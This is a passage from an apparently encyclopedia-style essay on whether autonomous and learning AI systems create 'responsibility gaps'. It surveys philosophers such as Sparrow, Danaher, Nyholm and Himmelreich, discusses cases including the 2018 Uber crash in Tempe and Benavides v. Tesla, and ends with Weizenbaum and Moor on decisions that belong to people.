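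In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. It has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for somebody else. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face war crime charges.

Sparrow considers the programmer first. If the manufacturer warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, those who sent it into battle anyway accepted that risk. More importantly, an autonomous system can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

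The commanding officer seems a more promising candidate for blame, because an officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts that the same reasoning applies to existing weapons. But people call a weapon "smart" because it can choose its own targets, and he thinks that the more it really chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer for its choices.

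The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow thinks we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that we can punish it only if it can suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy or remorse. An army could destroy the aircraft or give it electric shocks, but this would not be punishment unless the aircraft suffered. If machines could suffer in this way, armies would have to care about losing them as they do about losing soldiers, which would defeat a main purpose of building them.

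Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who act on their own decisions but do not understand them well enough to be responsible. An army that uses such a weapon can either punish the officer for something he did not control, which is unfair to him, or punish nobody, which is unfair to the victims. Requiring human approval for each attack would avoid the problem for now, but Sparrow expects armies to drop this requirement because combat is becoming too fast for people and an enemy can cut the radio link.

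The argument depends on what "autonomous" means. Sparrow says that nobody else is responsible for what an autonomous agent does. This is plausible for a being with moral autonomy, such as a grown-up child, but it does not follow for a weapon that only selects targets without help, as Sparrow concedes in his comparison with artillery. The argument therefore applies only to machines somewhere between a missile and a person, and he gives no precise test for when a machine has enough autonomy for it to apply.

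Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers also raises a problem for his argument. Most people would blame a commander who sends children into battle for the killings that follow, even though he doesn't control each shot. And if Sparrow is right that using autonomous weapons is wrong, an officer who knows this and uses them anyway does wrong, so it is less unfair to blame him for the results. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, rejects Sparrow's conclusion on different grounds and assigns responsibility to the military chain of command.

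### Four gaps and one late ambulance

Matthias and Sparrow are mostly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI can create gaps in several kinds of responsibility:

- culpability, or blameworthiness for wrongdoing;
- moral accountability, which is answerability to other individuals;
- public accountability, which is the answerability of officials to a public forum that can judge them;
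- active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm and promote shared goals in the first place.

They also argue that learning is only one cause of these gaps. Companies and bureaucracies can create gaps in culpability without any AI, because many people may each contribute too little to a harm to deserve blame for it.

Suppose a city's ambulance service uses a program to rank emergency calls. It ranks Mr Haddad's heart attack as minor, the ambulance comes forty minutes late, and his heart is permanently damaged. Any one of the four gaps could occur here without the other three.

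To illustrate a gap in *culpability*, suppose the developers tested the program thoroughly, but the telephone company later changed how it compresses sound, which caused the program to classify breathless callers as calm. An experienced dispatcher who listened to Mr Haddad would have recognised an emergency, so the harm was avoidable, but nobody knew enough to avoid it. The service can explain all this to him and to the city council, and everyone took their duties seriously.

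Suppose instead that the supervisor responsible for checking low-ranked calls was drunk. He knew his duty and is plainly to blame, and the service gives the council a full account of how it chose, tested and supervised the program. But when Mrs Haddad asks the dispatcher why she sent the ambulance to someone else first, the dispatcher can only say that the other caller had a higher score. Not even the developers know what produced the scores, so there is a gap in *moral accountability*.

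If the program displays its reasons, the dispatcher can explain her decision to Mrs Haddad, and the drunk supervisor is still to blame. But the council may also ask why the program ranks chest pain in a young person below a fall in an old one. The service replies that a contractor set the priorities, and the contractor says they are a trade secret, which leaves a gap in *public accountability*. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite real cases, from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, in which private contractors could not or would not explain why the systems they supplied for US welfare benefits had failed.

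A gap in *active responsibility* occurs before the harm. The engineers think their job is to make the program fast, and the managers think safety is the engineers' job, so nobody asks what happens when the program misunderstands a caller. After the harm, the staff explain themselves to the Haddads and the council, and the managers accept the blame because they could easily have asked.

Different gaps need different remedies. Software that explains its scores would help Mrs Haddad in the second version, but there would still be no one to blame in the first. Only the gap in culpability, and perhaps the part of the gap in moral accountability that depends on opaque software, supports the view that no one is responsible. In the other two, the contractor could answer the council but refuses to, and the managers had a duty they failed to notice.

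Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias and Sparrow "fatalists" for treating the responsibility gap as intractable. They think a commander with enough knowledge and training can be culpable for choosing to deploy an unpredictable system that kills civilians. But they don't think existing standards settle who is culpable, because it is still unclear what a careful developer or user of AI should have tested for, and so what they should have known, whereas engineers have standards of reasonable care for bridges.

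### Wanting to punish someone

Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, distinguishes gaps in compensation from gaps in punishment. The compensation gap is easier to close, because the law can make a manufacturer pay without proof of fault, or an insurance fund can pay the victim. Retribution requires someone who deserves to suffer, and Danaher thinks a person deserves this only if they acted intentionally, recklessly or with gross negligence.

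Danaher argues that people look for someone to punish when an agent causes harm, and that robots will cause more harm as they take over more tasks. Robots probably lack the mental capacities needed to deserve blame. Their makers often neither intended the harm nor behaved recklessly, and where large teams build a robot, each member may deserve only a little blame. Many people will therefore want to punish someone when nobody deserves it. As evidence of this desire, Danaher cites experiments in which people punished those who broke a group's rules even when doing so left them worse off. He also cites studies by Carlsmith and Darley suggesting that people punish according to what offenders deserve, even when they say they favour deterrence.

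A believer in retribution might say that if nobody deserves punishment, there is no gap, since nobody is escaping what they deserve. Danaher accepts this, but for him the gap is between people's desire to punish and what would be fair. He worries that people will punish someone who doesn't deserve it, or lose trust in the law and take revenge themselves. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) instead challenges the desire to punish, with a debunking argument against the intuitions behind it.

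One way to close the gap is to hold senior managers responsible for their robots, as commanders are for their troops. Danaher takes this seriously but points to the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom the United States executed in 1946 for his troops' war crimes even though he allegedly didn't know about them because communications had broken down. A strict rule may punish people unfairly, but relaxing it may reopen the gap. Strict rules could also delay useful inventions such as safer cars.

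More recent experiments suggest that people do connect humans with what AI systems do. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a developer to be about as much a cause of harm as the human user when the AI had little agency. When the AI had medium agency, they judged the developer to be about as much a cause as the AI. The developer had the weakest causal control of anyone involved. The paper concludes that its results run counter to the responsibility gap. The results do count against a prediction that people will stop connecting any human with what a machine does. But they do not show that blaming the developer would be fair, which Matthias denies. Danaher would expect people to look for a human to blame whether or not anyone deserved it.

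### What a gap would cost

Defenders of the view worry that victims will go without redress. Compensation schemes can largely solve this problem. Michigan's settlement with benefit claimants shows that a state can pay without a court deciding which official was to blame.

They also worry about deterrence, because designers, managers and regulators have less reason to prevent harm if they can expect a good excuse when it happens. Making companies pay helps, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that some can easily afford the fine. Companies also pay only after someone has proved a harm, so a company that takes reckless risks but happens to cause no harm pays nothing.

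When a machine causes harm, the hardest thing to replace is an explanation from someone responsible. An organisation that chooses to use a machine benefits from it, and may then be able to tell the people it harms that nobody made the decision. Compensation does not give those people a reason for the decision or someone to argue with about it. This concern remains even if most gaps in blame turn out to be small, because powerful people can use the machine as an excuse whether or not the excuse is valid.

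### AI agents and formal models

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends Matthias's argument to AI agents. Users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control over an agent, because developers and users both give it instructions, and its tools and other agents also affect what it does. But employers lack complete control over their employees too, and people often still hold them responsible. The argument needs to show that nobody had *enough* control. Whether anyone did depends on what each party could have tested, limited or foreseen, which is partly a factual question for the agent incidents of 2026.

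Agents also raise problems that lifts and robot dogs did not. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent may keep operating after its owner has died, or that its controllers may hide behind anonymous shell companies. Hidden controllers may meet both conditions for blame, but they are hard to find. A dead owner may have been at fault for not arranging to have the agent stopped, but can no longer answer for that failure or correct it.

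Other researchers have tried to define responsibility gaps mathematically. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) presents an impossibility theorem for governing groups of people and AI agents. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, study groups whose members act one after another, each knowing what the earlier ones did. They count a member as responsible for a bad outcome if that member could have prevented it, whatever the others did.

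For example, 15 kg of a pollutant will kill the fish in a river, and factories A and B have 20 kg each. A decides first whether to dump its pollutant. Let (1,0) mean that A dumps and B does not. After (0,1), B is responsible, because it could have kept the fish alive. After (1,0) or (1,1), B is not responsible, because A had already killed them. But A isn't responsible either, since B might have killed them anyway and A could not guarantee otherwise. The responsibility gap is therefore

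G = {(1,0), (1,1)}.

But A could have avoided G by not dumping, because then either the fish would have lived or B would have been responsible. Jiang and Naumov say that A has *second-order responsibility*, meaning that A is responsible for the fact that no one is responsible. They prove that if n members each act once, then after any bad outcome at least one of them is responsible at order n or lower. Checking how many orders a particular group needs may be hard. Deciding whether responsibility up to order d closes the gap is Π₂d₊₁-complete, which means it is as hard as evaluating logical formulas with 2d + 1 alternating layers of "for all" and "there is".

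The idea is useful for AI, because a developer who releases a system without records or limits may be responsible for nobody being able to answer for it later. But the theorem assumes that each member knows what the earlier ones did, and a company that buys a learned system often doesn't know what its developer has made. The definition of responsibility is also very demanding. If A dumps 20 kg of poison and the fish die, most people would blame A straight away, whatever B might have done.

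## The view that people remain responsible

Many philosophers think that Matthias and Sparrow start looking for a responsible person too late. By the time a learning machine does something nobody predicted, people have designed it, sold it, bought it and switched it on, and somebody could have decided otherwise at each step. On this view, a machine's autonomy can make it hard to work out who is responsible, but somebody usually is. Defenders of the view give different reasons for it, and an objection that refutes one of their arguments often doesn't apply to the others.

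### A landmine and a learning worm

Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), lists five conditions for behaviour to count as an action open to moral judgement. The agent must have mental states, including an intention to act. It must do something outwardly. Its mental states must cause what it does, the behaviour must have an effect, and the effect must fall on someone who can be made better or worse off by it. A computer that turns off a life-support machine meets the last four conditions but fails the first, because it never forms an intention to act, which Johnson thinks only a free being can do. Beliefs and desires don't determine whether someone acts, since two men may believe the same things about a woman, both want to stop her and both have a gun within reach, yet only one of them shoots.

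This argument depends on human freedom, so Tollon's complaint about free will applies to it. Johnson has another argument that doesn't depend on freedom. She points out that a computer, unlike a rock, was designed to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. She calls this the computer's intentionality, and concludes that computers are "moral entities" though they are not moral agents. If a child steps on a landmine years after a battle and dies, neither the designers nor the soldiers meant to kill that child. But the designers made a device that explodes under any sufficient weight, and the soldiers chose the field, so a complete explanation of the death has to include them.

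Johnson then replaces the landmine with a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm in them. The program learns which technique works best on which kind of machine, so after a while neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it gets in. Johnson thinks people are still responsible, because someone programmed it to learn, and people who release a program they don't fully understand are taking a risk with others.

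The argument shows that harm done by a machine is always partly some person's doing, but it is less clear that it shows anyone is to blame. The worm is an easy case because its designer set out to break into computers. A harder case is a program that looks for vulnerable computers in order to repair them, but crashes a hospital's computers using a technique it has learned. Its designer's intentions still explain why the program was there. Whether she is at fault depends on how careful she was, and Johnson tells designers to be careful without saying how much care is enough.

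### Owners who would like to be let off

In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) starts from the premise that people own robots. By "slaves" she means servants that people own, and she denies that robots are people. When a tool causes damage, the operator is ordinarily at fault, or the manufacturer if the tool was badly made. Bryson sees no technical reason to treat an autonomous gun differently. Nobody expects a cash machine or a dishwasher to be a moral agent, and being more dangerous does not make a gun one.

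Her more distinctive claim is that treating a machine as responsible is a choice, and a bad one because it lets people evade responsibility. She compares it to blaming only the privates for the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, the American-run prison in Iraq, and ignoring the chain of command that created the conditions there. Her more everyday example is an unstaffed railway station. It may sell tickets in more languages than a village clerk could, but when a train fails to make its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or to find the passengers a taxi to the airport. The railway has saved a salary and also reduced what passengers can demand of it, from what a reasonable person could do to what the machine can do. The railway largely sets that limit itself, since it decides how much to spend on the machine.

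This is a good reason to be suspicious when an organisation blames its software. But it is an argument about incentives, and incentives don't settle what a particular person deserves. Someone could accept the argument and still think that an officer or engineer had done nothing wrong. Punishing her anyway, to keep others careful, would be the scapegoating that Danaher fears. So Bryson's argument is much stronger for legal liability and answerability than for blame.

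### Robbing a bank with a child

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, accepts that self-driving cars are agents of a kind. Such a car pursues a goal based on what its sensors register, follows traffic rules, and defers to someone who can take over or change its software. But it is not a responsible agent because, much like a small child, it can't discuss the reasons for what it did or defend itself against criticism.

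Nyholm then compares two things a child might do while a parent watches. If she plays with her toys because she wants to, she is acting on her own. If she rakes leaves because her father told her to, and he corrects her when she misses a patch, the two of them are raking the garden together, even if she does most of the raking. He thinks self-driving cars and military robots are like the child raking leaves, because people set their goals. For example, a person decides to buy groceries, and the car drives to the store.

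In Nyholm's main example, an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative. The child holds the gun and carries out most of the robbery, while the adult supervises and would step in if necessary. Almost everyone would readily hold the adult responsible, and the child's unpredictability would not excuse him. Nyholm notes that someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device controlled by a randomising algorithm is responsible for the harm it does.

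It is harder to say who is responsible when an automated car crashes. Nyholm discusses two crashes from 2016. In February one of Google's test cars hit a bus, and Google accepted some of the responsibility. In May a Tesla in "autopilot" mode hit a truck that its sensors had missed, killing the man inside the car, and Tesla said that the customer is always in control and responsible. Nyholm suggests asking who supervises the car, who can stop it, whose driving preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe how it behaves, and who understands roughly how it works. These may be different parties. An owner chooses the destination, for instance, while the company determines through its updates how the car drives. Nyholm doesn't try to say how responsibility should be divided between them.

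de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, argues that worries about gaps are therefore still justified, at least where several people are involved and there is no obvious shared collaboration among them. She is right that the bank robbery is persuasive partly because it has only one adult. But not knowing which of several people is responsible is different from there being nobody, just as an unsolved murder still has a murderer. Nyholm does concede that a real gap could open if people completely lost control of a robot. He thinks this is a reason to build machines that people can stop and update, and that it tells us little about who is responsible for the ones they can.

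### What a commander controls

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, takes on Matthias and Sparrow on their own ground. He grants that responsibility requires control and adopts a demanding definition of it. A commander has control over whether an outcome *x* occurs if there is an order she can give such that:

- if she gave the order, *x* would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
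- if she did not give it, *x* would not occur in any of them.

Suppose a commander orders an autonomous weapon to bomb a certain compound. If the weapon is reliable, she controls whether it bombs the compound. Now suppose she sends it to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, without radio contact. It bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, having mistaken them for legitimate targets. She did not control whether it bombed those soldiers, because in similar situations the same order would have led it to a different target or to none. But she did control whether the weapon was out there, where it would bomb some target or none. Himmelreich calls this a *probabilistic outcome*. By controlling it, she controlled the risk of harm, provided she had a real choice about deploying the weapon.

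Himmelreich denies that the commander is responsible for the deaths of those particular soldiers. This may seem wrong, but he defends it with the case of a killer who has two victims and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer controls whether one of them dies but not which one, and nobody would think less badly of him for that. One could object that the killer, unlike the commander, has bad intentions, so Himmelreich gives a second case. The leader of a mountain rescue service sends rangers to an injured climber, knowing that the attempt is dangerous, and the climber and a ranger die. She hoped that both would survive, but she still has to answer for her decision to take the risk.

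These two examples support different conclusions. The killer is to blame because somebody is murdered whatever the machine does. The commander's order could have ended without any unlawful deaths, so she is much more like the rescue leader, who must answer for her decision but may not be to blame for anything. Himmelreich says blame depends on further facts, such as what evidence the commander had and whether she was reckless. He also separates control from the knowledge condition, which she might not meet. So there may still be no one to blame when a careful commander's weapon kills the wrong people. Matthias could accept nearly all of this. Himmelreich's account is a more serious problem for Sparrow, because it identifies someone the relatives of the dead can question.

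### Would a gap in blame matter?

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects both the pessimists who want to halt the technology and the optimists who want to bridge the gap, since he thinks no gap exists. He sees holding others responsible as a flexible practice that people can extend to new kinds of agent. After an accident, they can demand explanations, correct the system or restrict what it does without first finding a single culprit.

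Whether retraining a faulty system can replace blaming a person depends on what blame is for. If blame is mainly meant to improve future behaviour, retraining does much of what blame would. If resentment makes sense only towards someone who could have cared about the victim and did not, retraining only repairs the system. *Responsibility gaps and technology* traces much of the debate to this older disagreement about the "reactive attitudes", such as resentment and gratitude. New facts about AI seem unlikely to resolve that disagreement.

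Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, puts the burden on those who worry about such gaps to show more precisely when they occur and why they would be bad. In the earlier example of the surgical robot, it would be strange to want the careless surgeons back just to have someone to blame.

Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that nobody can believe in responsibility gaps and be indifferent to them, because a gap means that something is missing. He is probably right about what the word "gap" means, but Königs could stop using it and say that nobody is to blame for some harms, and his case would be about as strong.

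Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) take roughly this position in *The risks of autonomous machines*. They hold that there are no responsibility gaps. In their view, some harms from autonomous machines are blameless, and for the others, designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators deserve indirect blame for what they built or permitted. They think the real problem is that a machine may pose more risk than is morally acceptable, in which case it has a *control gap*.

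An advantage of this proposal is that inspectors can find control gaps before anyone is hurt. If a delivery robot fails to stop for one wheelchair in fifty, it has a control gap whether or not it ever hits anyone. It is harder to decide what counts as acceptable, particularly when the people at risk are not the ones who benefit. For example, the robot may endanger people in wheelchairs while delivering parcels sooner to other people.

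### Volunteers and artificial persons

The philosopher Maximilian Kiener grants for the sake of argument that some gaps in responsibility are real, and asks whether people can close them by choosing to. In other cases, people change what they owe each other just by saying something. A patient who consents to an operation makes permissible what would otherwise be an assault, and someone who makes a promise creates an obligation. Kiener argues that a person can similarly make herself answerable for harm that an AI system causes, either before or after it happens.

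Kiener contrasts this with an earlier proposal by Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, in which a commander accepts blame and punishment in advance for whatever her autonomous weapons do. He rejects it, and it seems that agreeing to take the blame can't make someone blameworthy. A man who offers to go to prison in place of his brother, a thief, does not become a thief himself. But people can take on a duty to explain, apologise and help put things right.

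If Mr Haddad's ambulance came forty minutes late although nobody had been careless, the medical director could visit him and say that she will answer for what happened. He would then have somebody to question, and a grievance if she stopped returning his calls. But she doesn't have to visit him. Those with the most to lose by answering can keep quiet, and a company could persuade a junior manager to volunteer instead. A regulator could require a named senior person to accept this role before the system goes into use. That seems sensible, but that person would then be answerable because of the law and their job, and their own declaration would add very little. Kiener's idea is most useful for the cases that such rules miss.

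Legal personhood would instead place some of the responsibility on the AI system. The law already treats companies as persons that can own property, make contracts and appear in court. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can take apart, so an AI agent could make contracts and face sanctions without being conscious or having a vote. The paper uses maritime law as its model. Shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay those it has harmed. A court could likewise seize the money of an AI agent whose owner has died, or "arrest" its software. Each agent would need a stable identity, perhaps through registration, so that the authorities could find it.

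This could help with agents that have no owner, but for agents with owners it invites the abuse that Bryson warns about. A company could give its riskiest work to an agent with €500 in its account and tell the victims to sue the agent. A ship makes a good defendant because it is valuable and has to come into port, whereas a program may own nothing and its operator can copy it to another country in seconds. A state could require every agent to carry insurance, but it could just as well require the owner to buy it, without making the software a person. Even a well-insured artificial person would solve only the problem of compensation, because it would not be to blame for anything unless it were also a moral agent.

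### The woman in the test car

An organisation can satisfy the principle that people remain responsible by blaming whichever person was closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this problem the *moral crumple zone*, a term she used in a 2016 conference paper and its 2019 journal version. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish compares this to the way the nearest human operator, who had little control over what the system did, takes the blame for an accident and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

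On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to watch the road and take over when necessary, was alone in the car.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 100 metres away. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then switched between several categories, including "other" and bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software no longer used her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not predict that she would walk in front of the car. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

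With 1.2 seconds left, the software registered that a collision was imminent. It still did not brake, because Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. It began to slow the car and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact. The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving.

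The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also listed contributing factors at Uber, including poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and too little protection against operator complacency, and attributed all of these to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The board also criticised Arizona's oversight of the tests and mentioned Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

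In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez doesn't fully fit Elish's description. She could have watched the road and knew that it was her job, so she met both conditions for blame. Engineers and managers arguably met them too. The engineers had built the car to rely on her during the second when it would not brake, and the managers had left her to watch the road alone, although people who monitor a reliable machine for hours are known to stop paying attention. If she was treated unjustly, it was less because she was found at fault than because she was the only person prosecuted.

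The Tempe case also shows a danger in Nyholm's approach. In one of his examples, he holds a passenger responsible for a self-driving car because she supervises it and would take over if necessary. The same reasoning would hold only Vasquez responsible in Tempe. His longer list of questions gives a better result because it also brings in Uber. The car followed Uber's preferences about when to brake, and Uber's engineers understood how it worked much better than Vasquez did.

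### Dividing the fault in Florida

Civil courts can often divide fault between several parties, as a Miami jury did in August 2025 in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that in April 2019 George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 miles per hour while bending down to look for a phone he had dropped. He hit a parked SUV with two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. The car had Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to keep watching the road.

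The jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It awarded $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, so more than four-fifths of what Tesla has to pay is punishment. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury held the driver primarily responsible and that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. The first point is weaker than it looks, because punitive damages depend on how badly a party behaved, not on how much it contributed compared with the others. A company could be a third responsible for a crash and still have been reckless. Whether Tesla was reckless is the more important question, and the two sides disagree about it.

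McGee and Vasquez both looked away from the road because of a phone, but Vasquez was an employee whose job was to watch for the software's mistakes, while McGee was a customer. His expectations of the car depended partly on what Tesla had told its customers. This matters for the knowledge condition, because if Tesla misled him about how safe Autopilot was, he is somewhat less to blame for trusting it and Tesla is more to blame. He would still be at fault, since drivers know they should watch the road even without a manufacturer's warning.

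Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Angulo and the estate defended the verdict in September, arguing that the jury had heard enough evidence that Tesla misled McGee and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In November, Tesla urged the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, had caused the collision (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

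## The view that some decisions belong to people

Some people object to machines making certain decisions even when the machine makes no mistake and everyone knows who is responsible for it. If a program gave a burglar the same sentence the wisest judge in the country would have chosen, they would say the court had still wronged him.

This view is easy to confuse with doubts about how well machines decide. One way to separate them is to imagine a machine that decides as well as the best human. If an objection to letting machines make a decision would not apply to that machine, the objection is about performance, and better engineering could resolve it.

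### Weizenbaum's judge and Moor's doctor

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a program called ELIZA in the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed into questions. He was dismayed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding from choosing. According to Just Tech's summary of the book, deciding is computation, so people can program it, while choosing comes from judgement, which can include emotions and other things that can't be expressed as numbers. For example, a program can decide which of two routes is shorter. A woman choosing between a job abroad and staying near her sick father has no common measure for the two, and her choice also settles what kind of daughter she will be.

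Weizenbaum thought some decisions should not be left to computers even if computers were able to make them. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) reports that he was willing to grant that a robot might one day develop a sense of itself, and even to consider it a kind of animal. He accepted that computers could make judicial decisions, sometimes correctly, but he thought they would always do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". According to *The Limits of Computation*, he also worried that computers had strengthened an older pressure on people to see themselves as mechanisms.

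Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, replied that how well a computer can perform an intellectual task is an empirical question. Weizenbaum considered computers outsiders to human affairs, and Moor answered that outsiders may lack information but an informed outsider can be competent. For example, a computer never gets an infection but may be very good at deciding how to treat one. Moor's example was MYCIN, a program with over 200 rules that recommended antibiotics for hospital patients. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases, and it could explain how it arrived at them.

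Moor thought that the way to check a computer's competence depends on the kind of decision it makes. Someone who bets on horses has a record of wins and losses, so it hardly matters whether he can explain his bets. But it may be impossible to say which of a professor's grades are correct, so people have to look at her reasons. Moor thought people could evaluate a computer judge in the same way, by the quality of its justifications. This has become harder since 1979, because MYCIN's explanations listed rules it had actually used, whereas a language model can write a persuasive justification that has little to do with how it reached its decision.

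Moor also asks what Weizenbaum means by "bases". If he means the computer's justifications, they could be acceptable. If he means its internal workings, he has to explain why those should matter to a defendant who gets a fair sentence and a good justification for it. Weizenbaum didn't explain this, but several later philosophers have tried.

### The one limit Moor accepts

Moor rejects nearly all the rules he considers about what computers should never do, including the rule that they should never make a decision people cannot override. If computers drove far more safely than people, and accidents soared whenever passengers took over, he thinks there would be a persuasive moral case for not letting passengers take over. He does accept that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or how to rank them. We judge all other decisions by those goals and values, so we would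 have no further standard for judging a change to them.

Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, replies that computers cannot be kept from choosing values, because values are intertwined with the way computers make decisions. Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* gives an example of how this can happen. A bank may want its lending program to avoid risky borrowers even if it also turns away some safe ones, which puts the bank's security ahead of accuracy about the applicants. Moor could say that the bank's managers chose this ranking, but perhaps they chose only the general aim, and the program's training determined how many safe borrowers it would refuse for each bad loan it avoided. So people can probably keep control over goals they state in general terms, but the ranking is much harder to control, because a learned system settles so much of it in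 individual cases.

### Can anyone write moral judgement down?

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two arguments against autonomous weapons that they hoped would hold however good the technology became. Danaher set out the simpler one on his blog, in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015). In outline, it runs:

1. Machines can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify it, meaning reduce it to a complete list of principles.
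2. Nobody can codify moral judgement.
3. So machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

Purves and his co-authors base the second premise on work by philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will sometimes give the wrong answer. Jonathan Dancy went further and held that the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another. If a remark would make everyone laugh, that is usually a reason to make it, but at a funeral it may be a reason to keep quiet.

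In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow gives examples from war. A man carrying a rifle may be a fighter, or he may live where carrying one is a matter of honour. Children sometimes climb on old tanks in playgrounds. Telling whether a killing is murder requires applying concepts such as intention, legitimacy and justice, and Sparrow doubted that any computer could do this reliably in the foreseeable future.

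Danaher disputes the first premise, arguing that a system that learns from cases does not need anyone to write its principles down. Current language models have since strengthened this reply. They can discuss the man with the rifle and the children on the tank, although no programmer listed those cases or the principles that distinguish them. This shows that a machine need not work from a complete moral code, though it doesn't show that these models judge such cases well enough to be trusted with a weapon.

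The argument also gives no reason to object to a machine that decides as well as the best human, since its conclusion is that no such machine could exist. It is still a good warning about systems that do apply fixed rules, such as a Michigan system that treated an unanswered letter as fraud.

### Doing the right thing for no reason

The other argument is that even if a machine might always do the right thing, it would not do so for the right reasons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think that acting for a reason requires something like an attitude towards it, and that machines have no such attitudes. They imagine a sociopathic soldier who follows orders and kills only legitimate targets but cannot be moved by moral considerations. Most people would be uneasy about an army that recruited such soldiers as a matter of policy, and autonomous weapons cannot be moved by moral considerations either.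 The philosopher Martin Peterson similarly says, in an interview with Texas A&M University (2025), that AI can produce the same decisions as people without being a moral agent.

The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Moral Minds, Intelligent Machines* (2019) illustrates the distinction with a case from research by Michael Laakasuo and colleagues. A chief physician orders a nurse to give medication to an unwilling patient. The nurse refuses out of concern for the patient's autonomy, knowing that he can do without the drug. Suppose instead that the nurse is a robot that refuses because its developers trained it to refuse in such cases. The patient avoids the drug either way, but only the human nurse has shown him respect.

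Unlike the argument about rules, this objection still applies to a machine that decides as well as the best human, but it is less clear how much weight it has. The patient might reasonably prefer a robot that always refuses to a nurse who respects him but sometimes gives in. The example of the sociopathic soldier may also make the objection look stronger than it is, because people expect a real sociopath to behave badly when nobody is watching. If they were certain he never would, they would probably be much less uneasy, though perhaps not entirely comfortable.

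Danaher asks readers to compare a soldier who attacks the wrong target 20% of the time with a weapon that does so 5% of the time. Someone who insists on the soldier accepts 150 more wrongful attacks per 1,000 so that a being who understands moral reasons chooses the targets. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser say that a weapon's lack of right reasons always counts against using it, but that a large enough improvement in its decisions could outweigh this. This objection is therefore decisive only when people and machines perform about equally well.

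They also wanted an objection that would not apply to driverless cars, which most people welcome. This is difficult because a car may occasionally have to swerve towards one person to avoid another and, like the weapon, it will not act for moral reasons. At most, the objection applies less to cars because such choices are a rare side effect of driving, whereas the weapon's purpose is to choose whom to kill.

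### Machines to which nothing matters

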